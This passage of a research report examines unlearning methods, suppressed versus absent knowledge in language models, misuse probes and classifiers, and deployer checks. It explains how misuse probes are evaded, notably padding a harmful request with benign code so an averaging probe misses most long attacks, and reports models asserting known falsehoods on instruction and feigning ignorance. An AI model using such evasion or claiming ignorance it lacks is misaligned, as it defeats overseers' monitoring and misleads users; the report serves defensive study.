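| LUNAR | Says it can't determine the answer | Replies contain 2–4% of the true answers' words | 86–99% of the words in retained answers, for facts from original training |
| Gated redirection | False or vague answer | Same results as with the original wording | Utility within 0.01 of the original on Llama |
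| Nullify | Declines or avoids the answer | 21.8% of replies contain the true answer, down from 47.8% | Utility unchanged at 0.62 |
| REDaCT | Says it doesn't know | No leaked answers on questions that combine several facts | Utility of 0.771–0.786, compared with 0.787 before |

The studies use different measures, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. REDaCT's result comes from new questions that each draw on about three of the originals, rather than rewordings of a single question.

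Nullify's effect carried over only partly to rephrased questions. With the original wording, the share of replies containing the true answer fell by 74%, from 97.5% to 25.3%. With rephrased questions, it fell by 54%. A model retrained without the facts gave the true answer to 12.8% of the rephrased questions, presumably by guessing. Nullify's utility score stayed the same, but the probability the model gave to correct answers about the retained authors fell from 0.99 to between 0.86 and 0.88.

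These methods are popular with researchers because they are fast. On one graphics processor, Nullify took about 5 minutes to process a request covering 5% of TOFU, LUNAR took about 6, and retraining took about 300. Turani and colleagues also split such a request into ten parts and handled them one after another with no loss of performance, while most methods that change weights got much worse.

### Absent, unretrieved and unstated knowledge

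When a model says it doesn't know something, the user can't tell which of three situations is behind the reply.

| Knowledge | Inside the model | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The weights hold no usable trace of the fact. | The model does no better than one that never saw the fact, however the tester asks. |
| Unretrieved | The weights hold the fact, but the model doesn't form the answer. | The true answer has a low probability, but only while the intervention is active or only for some kinds of question. |
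| Unstated | The model forms the answer and then says it doesn't know. | The true answer appears in the reasoning, or the model picks it when it has to choose. |

Kim and colleagues show that forming an answer and stating it are separate steps. They trained one Llama model on all of TOFU and another on everything except the chosen authors. The second model still predicted 61% of the tokens in answers about those authors, because many of those tokens are ordinary words or repeat the question. When they copied a single activation from the first model into the second at each step, accuracy rose to 100%. The second model had never learned these facts, so the activation must have contained the answer, and the remaining layers only had to express it as tokens. The layer at which the answer was complete varied widely between questions.

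Training a model to say "I don't know" often changes its answers without removing its knowledge. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, trained models to refuse questions about famous people. This cut the probability of the right answer by 58% on direct questions, which resembled the training examples, but by 34% on fill-in-the-blank questions and only 5% on multiple-choice ones.

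Turani and colleagues found something similar when they kept their gate but replaced the redirection with an instruction to refuse. On a measure of forgetting that runs from 0 to 1, the 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.07 before any intervention, 0.13 with the instruction and 0.68 with the redirection. The instruction kept the model from stating the answers, but the model still assigned them almost the same probability as before.

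REDaCT is the clearest example of a system that hides knowledge the model still has. In a test with 400 questions about subjects the model was supposed to forget, the classifier found a leak in the model's initial output every time. The model retrieved the facts, and the system removed them before the user saw the reply.

The redirection methods fit "unretrieved" better, though none of them shows that the knowledge is absent. In Turani and colleagues' test on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, gated redirection lowered accuracy from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to guessing, while general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point. The method left the weights unchanged, so the model still held everything it had learned. A score near chance therefore doesn't show whether a model lacks the knowledge or fails to retrieve it.

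TOFU's *forget quality* has the same limitation. It is the p-value of a statistical test comparing the unlearned model with one retrained without the facts. A value near 1 means the test detected no difference in the relative probabilities the two models assign to true and false answers. Nullify scored 0.96 on a 5% forget set without changing any weights.

Suppressed knowledge can sometimes be recovered, so the difference between suppressing knowledge and removing it matters most when a company releases a model's weights. Turani and colleagues recommend their method only for models whose weights stay private.

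### What an unlearned model should say

Researchers disagree about what counts as success. Shen and colleagues want the model to say clearly that it can't answer. Kim and colleagues object that a model that has never seen the facts doesn't behave this way. They asked models to name a made-up geology author, who was called Hina Ameen. The model trained without this author invented the name Anaya Jehangir, and so did the model unlearned with their method, TULIP. The model unlearned with LUNAR replied that the name was not provided. By Kim and colleagues' standard, the invented name is the better result.

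That standard makes sense for undoing the effect of certain training data, but it is a poor one for preventing hallucinations, because a confident false answer counts as a success. Saying "I don't know" avoids the false answer, but it may not be honest if the model still knows the fact.

Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, want a model to lose its knowledge of a chosen subject and then admit that it lacks it, which they call "honest ignorance". They work with models that read images as well as text, and use invented people with photographs and biographies. One part of their training lowers the probability of words that reveal the answer, such as a name, and another part teaches the model to decline.

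One test of the result made the model choose among four options, with no chance to refuse. A version that had only been steered to refuse picked the right answer 45.8% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. After the combined training, the right answer was the model's top choice 15.8% of the time and its last choice 24.2% of the time. The test included the last choice because if a model always ranked the right answer last, someone could still identify it from the ranking.

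Both parts of the training were necessary. With only the refusal training, the model picked the right answer 50% of the time, and with only the suppression, it did so 58% of the time. The combined result is the best evidence here of a model that declines and also no longer favors the true answer. It doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent, since these tests might miss traces of it.

### Leaving the subject out of the training data

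The most direct way to keep a model from learning about a subject is to filter documents about it out of the training data. If the filter catches all the relevant material, the model never gains the knowledge that unlearning would otherwise try to block or erase after training.

But a developer has to choose the subjects in advance and can't afford to retrain a large model for every later request. Filtering therefore suits a stable list of dangerous subjects better than a steady flow of privacy requests. Invented authors are also unusually easy to filter out. Knowledge of a real field is spread over many documents, and a capable model may be able to infer some of the removed information from related material left in the training data.

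The retrained models in the unlearning studies are a small-scale version of filtering, because researchers fine-tuned them on everything except the chosen facts. One invented a contract date and another invented an author's name, so missing knowledge does not by itself make a model decline. A developer who filters out a subject still has to train the model to recognise that questions about it are beyond its knowledge, using the same methods as for ordinary gaps. The model's signal that it lacks knowledge may be more reliable for filtered subjects, because there is no stored answer for training to override.

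Retrained models also sometimes give the right answer. In Zhai and colleagues' tests with fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice prompts, 21% of the retrained model's replies contained the true answer. A tester should therefore compare a filtered model with the rate expected from guessing rather than with zero.

Filtering controls only what the model learns in training. Shen and colleagues note that when facts a model was retrained without appear in the prompt, it can use them as though it had always known them. If the system has a search tool, the developer also has to control what the model can look up.

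## What can go wrong when the boundary serves as a safeguard

The argument for using a knowledge boundary as a safeguard has five steps:

1. A model carries a signal that separates questions it will answer correctly from questions it will get wrong.
2. Software or training can make the system decline when that signal predicts a wrong answer.
3. The answers that remain are therefore mostly correct.
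4. Language models do harm when they answer beyond their knowledge.
5. Declining beyond the boundary therefore prevents most of the harm.

Language models have a signal of whether they know an answer, although it misses confident errors. Declining questions based on this signal reduces wrong answers but also withholds some correct ones. The remaining answers are mostly correct as long as users' questions resemble the ones the developer calibrated on. The claim that declining prevents harm is weaker. It can prevent harm from wrong answers, such as a wrong drug dose or an invented court case. But someone who wants to break into a computer needs correct help, which a model can give only on subjects it knows, and the safeguard lets those answers through.

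Having a model decline the tasks it knows it would fail does little to prevent misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports a test in which a model makes 250 attempts to write working attack code for flaws, since patched, in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 5 succeeded 131 times, Mythos 5 221 times and Mythos 5.1 245 times. If each model had known exactly which attempts would fail and declined those, it would have declined 119, 29 and 5 of them, respectively. This would have prevented none of the successful attacks, and the most capable model would have declined the fewest attempts.

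Declining questions that a model doesn't know the answer to can limit errors, but limiting misuse also requires judging whether a subject is dangerous. A developer can try to make the model ignorant of dangerous subjects so that the same rule covers both, but someone still has to choose those subjects, and suppressed knowledge can sometimes be recovered.

### How laboratories use probes against misuse

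Google and Anthropic already use activation probes as safeguards in their products, but these probes check for harmful requests and do not measure what the model knows.

| | Probe for ignorance | Probe for misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Training label | Whether the model answered correctly | Whether the request or conversation is harmful |
| When the model learns more | The labels change | The labels stay the same |
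| People trying to defeat it | Few | Attackers, who adapt to it |
| After a flag | Decline or search | Ask a stronger classifier, block, or switch to a weaker model |

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Many harmless requests look similar, such as a question about how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax happened. The probe the team selected wrongly flagged 6.7% of these lookalikes and 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. It missed 8.6% of short attack prompts, and 42% when another model disguised the attacks as stories.

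Kramár and colleagues set the cut-off by weighting the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. This makes sense because attacks are rare, so a small false alarm rate affects far more people than a small miss rate.

They also tested a *cascade*, in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, the cascade had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone and cost about one-fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt. The error bars are wide, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

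Anthropic uses a similar design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). A linear probe trained on the protected model's activations screens every conversation, with its scores averaged over neighbouring tokens. A second stage combines the probe with a separate classifier. The two catch partly different attacks, so they work better together than either does alone.

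According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic and adds about 1% to computing costs on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic describes the internal pattern as something like "this seems harmful", which is a judgment about the request and does not indicate whether Claude knows the answer.

Fable's biology safeguards show how far the boundary of what a developer treats as dangerous can be from the boundary of what a model knows. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when a journalist asked Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" soon after its launch, the system switched to a weaker model. Fable surely knew the answer. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut such switches by about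 85% in testing. The update changed what Anthropic treats as dangerous, a policy choice that it can revise without changing what the model knows.

### Unfamiliar questions

A knowledge boundary can also fail at its proper task of limiting error. One cause is material that differs from the calibration data, and the difference need not be in the subject. Kramár and colleagues found that length alone could disable a misuse probe. The simplest probe averages its score over all $n$ tokens:

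$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that each score 3, and the probe flags any request whose average score is above 0. If the user adds 950 tokens of ordinary code that each score −1, the average falls to −0.8 and the request passes. In the tests, this type of probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones.

A probe that learns how much weight to give each token missed 10% of attacks at first, but 88% when the attacks were long. It raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts, so a developer who monitored only false alarms would have seen no problem. Only test cases with known answers reveal the failure. Using the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens, with learned weights, reduced the misses on long attacks to 3%. Training on long prompts also worked, but raised training costs 22-fold.

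When a probe is used to predict wrong answers, the warning sign is that high-scoring answers become less accurate in a sample that people have checked. A sudden change in how often the system declines questions on a subject takes less work to detect but is a less reliable sign. Until the developer has enough labelled questions on a new subject, the system should search for the answer or pass the question to a person, whatever the probe's score.

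### Model updates

A probe with weights $w$ is trained on the activations of one version of a model. If an update shifts every activation by a vector $\delta$, the probe's raw score (before the sigmoid) changes by $w \cdot \delta$. If $w \cdot \delta = 1$, a question that used to score 0.80 scores 0.92 and passes a cut-off of 0.9, even if the model's chance of answering it correctly is the same as before. The questions keep their order, so the AUROC doesn't change, but the shift can be detected by a change in accuracy at the cut-off.

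An update can also change how readily the model declines. On factual questions without access to documents, Mythos 5.1 declined less often than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. A threshold chosen for Mythos 5 might therefore let through too many errors from Mythos 5.1.

A probe may stop working when the model or its standing instructions change, so each probe should be tied to a model version and retested on a fixed set of labelled questions before every update to either. Systems that switch between models need a probe for each one. For example, when Fable 5.1 passes a request to Claude Opus 4.8, a knowledge probe trained on Fable's activations can't be expected to work on Opus's reply.

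### Less documented people and languages

Models know more about well-documented people, so an accurate detector will decline more questions about everyone else. In Cheang and colleagues' dataset, a perfect detector for LLaMA-3-8B would have declined 48% of the questions about the most popular people and 95% of the questions about the least popular.

A flawed detector can widen the gap between languages by withholding correct answers. The detector *MultiHaluDet*, for instance, scored much lower in Amharic than in English. Anthropic notes that the quality of Claude's output varies by language, so a cut-off set on English questions may be wrong for other languages.

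The developer should therefore measure, for each language and group, what share of the model's correct answers the system withholds. If that share is higher for Amharic, calibrating on Amharic questions may help. If the model simply knows less, calibration cannot help, and the system needs better training data or local sources to search. Lowering the cut-off would produce more answers, but also more false ones for users who may have fewer other sources for checking them.

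### Reading silence as proof

Users may assume that an answer without a warning is true. How much the absence of a warning tells them depends on the share of answers that are false ($e$), the detector's recall ($r$) and its false positive rate ($f$):

$$P(\text{false} \mid \text{no flag}) = \frac{e(1-r)}{e(1-r)+(1-e)(1-f)}$$

Suppose 5% of a model's answers are false, and a detector flags 70% of the false answers and 10% of the true ones. Then 1.7% of the unflagged answers are false. On a harder subject, where 20% of answers are false and the detector flags only 30% of them, 16% of the unflagged answers are false. The user sees no warning on unflagged answers in either case.

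Real detectors miss many errors. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a detector based on GPT-5-mini did not flag 2,524 of 10,066 passages that people had marked as hallucinations. About 64% of the unflagged passages had been labelled by mistake, but the other 900 or so were real errors that the detector missed.

Users may misread signals of a model's confidence. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users, one of whom took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer. They then showed 5,151 people a chatbot's reply about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, the average accuracy rating was 3.77 out of 5 when the indicator showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. Correct replies also averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, so the indicator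 affected ratings about as much as whether the reply was correct.

Both effects are small, and the study did not test what people infer when an answer has no warning. The closest evidence comes from labels on AI-generated images. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found in two experiments with 11,044 people that labelling only some content made the unlabelled content seem more authentic. Warnings on chatbot answers could well have the same effect.

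Warning users that a model may be wrong helps only to a degree. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews an experiment with 400 people in which disclaimers and highlighting of uncertain words sometimes reduced overreliance, but generally did not make people better at judging when to rely on the model. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites research in which confidence scores brought users' trust closer to the model's accuracy but did not improve their decisions, because users could not tell right answers from wrong ones with the same score.

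Sources seem more useful than explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. A product should therefore link to its sources. It should also distinguish "not checked" from "checked, no problem found". The developer can test whether users understand the difference by showing them unflagged answers, some of them false, and counting how many they accept.

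### Honesty about not answering

A model misleads its user when it responds "I don't know" to a question it could answer. A patient who is told that the model has no information about a drug interaction may conclude that no interaction is known. An open refusal, such as "I will not discuss this," doesn't mislead the patient and lets them know to ask someone else.

Hiding the reason for a refusal may be justified. An open refusal can show an attacker where the safeguards are, and refusing to discuss a named person can reveal that the person asked to have their data deleted. A neutral reply such as "I can't help with that here" avoids most of this disclosure without making a false statement, but the user doesn't learn whether the system lacks the answer or is withholding it.

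In June 2026, Anthropic tried safeguards that users could not see. The original system card for Fable 5, quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, said that these would make the model less effective at helping to develop leading language models, through methods such as steering vectors and altered prompts, on an estimated 0.03% of traffic. Requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry would instead go to Opus 4.8, and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's promise to inform users each time.

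The hidden safeguards drew strong criticism. Understanding AI quotes AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called a model that gets less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned". Anthropic soon replaced the hidden safeguards with a system that told users when it switched them to Opus 4.8. Secretly limiting a model causes much the same problem as feigned ignorance, because a user who gets a weak answer can't tell that a better answer exists.

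Published rules for model conduct also favour open refusal. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) lists honesty and factuality among the default behaviours in OpenAI's Model Spec, which tells models not to mislead users. Anthropic's constitution for Claude makes honesty closer to an absolute rule and forbids even white lies. It lets Claude decline without giving a reason, but says it is dishonest to deliberately weaken an answer and present it as Claude's best. Under either document, a developer would struggle to justify training a model to claim ignorance of something it knows.

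Models don't always follow such rules. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when the system's instructions called for it and the harm seemed low. A model might therefore comply if a business tells it to say it has no information on a subject, even when it does.

### Apparent ignorance in capability tests

Before releasing a model, developers test whether it has dangerous abilities. A success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. The model may lack the knowledge, but it may also have refused, given up early or been replaced by another model.

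Testing Fable 5.1 on cyberattacks would have given nearly the same scores as testing Opus 4.8, because Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged the tests so consistently that Opus 4.8 produced the answers. Anthropic therefore ran its tests on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off.

Giving up early had a smaller effect. On a test with 16 stages, Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.8 stages when it could stop at any time and 12.6 when the software told it to keep trying. For some tests, developers also use a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has reduced safety training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes this approach for simulated influence campaigns.

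The same caution applies to a model that has undergone unlearning or that declines through a knowledge boundary. The tester should switch off any safeguards they can, use several question formats, allow many attempts and compare the results with guessing. If the model still fails, the result applies only to the methods tried, and a more determined user might get more from it.

### What a deployer should check

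The measurements below are based on these failures. The intervals are suggestions for a product with steady traffic, as no published standard sets them. High-stakes uses need more frequent checks.

| Measure | How often | Act when |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and coverage at the cut-off, for each subject | Before launch, at every update, then monthly | Any subject exceeds its own error limit, even if the average is fine |
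| Confident errors, scored separately, with the tester's other validation checks | Before launch and at every model update | Recall is much lower than for other errors |
| The probe against the model's output probabilities | Before launch and at every model update | The probe adds nothing to the simpler signal |
| Planted questions with known answers, including long conversations | Daily | The system starts to miss errors it used to catch |
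| Errors among unflagged answers | Weekly, on a random sample | The error rate exceeds what users have been led to expect |
| Correct answers withheld, by language and by how well documented the subject is | Monthly | One group loses a much larger share than the others |
| What users take a missing warning to mean | Before launch and whenever the display changes | Many accept false answers because nothing flagged them |
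| Attacks that get past the misuse safeguard | Before launch, at every update, and continuously through outside testers | A method works on many harmful requests |

Comparing a probe with the model's output probabilities matters because the probe may not be the better detector. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that output confidence matched or beat probes in every model with more than 410 million parameters. The paper recommends probes mainly for flagging a question before the model answers, and advises combining them with output confidence.

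The weekly sample can be fairly small. If reviewers check 150 random unflagged answers and find no errors, the deployer can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 2%. Confirming a lower rate takes a proportionally larger sample, such as about 1,500 error-free answers for a rate below 0.2%.

If a wrong answer could cause serious harm, the second safeguard should be a check against an approved source or a review by a qualified person. This safeguard has to cover some answers that the probe scored highly, because checking only low-scoring answers would never catch a confident error.

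Preventing misuse requires a safeguard that screens requests and replies by subject and likely harm, no matter how accurately the model can answer. The best documented design is a probe followed by a separate classifier. The model's own refusals are not enough because they can weaken from one release to the next. Without its extra safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests to agents less often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison.

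A model's assessment of a conversation can serve as an additional safeguard. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to assess each conversation for harm just after it replies. At a 1% false positive rate, Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Because the assessment comes after the reply, it is better suited to finding misuse than to blocking it.

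The model's stated confidence is a poor basis for skipping the other checks. When Gondil asked models to predict their own refusals, GPT-5.2 gave the highest confidence rating to most of its predictions, including 80% of the wrong ones. Models also differ in which subjects they predict poorly. GPT-5.2 did worst on hate speech and fraud, while the two Claude models' predictions about hate speech were almost all correct.

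The deployer also has to decide in advance what happens if the misuse classifier stops working. Requests on high-risk subjects should then go to a weaker model or wait for a person to review them, because the knowledge boundary on its own would let through the requests the model can answer best.
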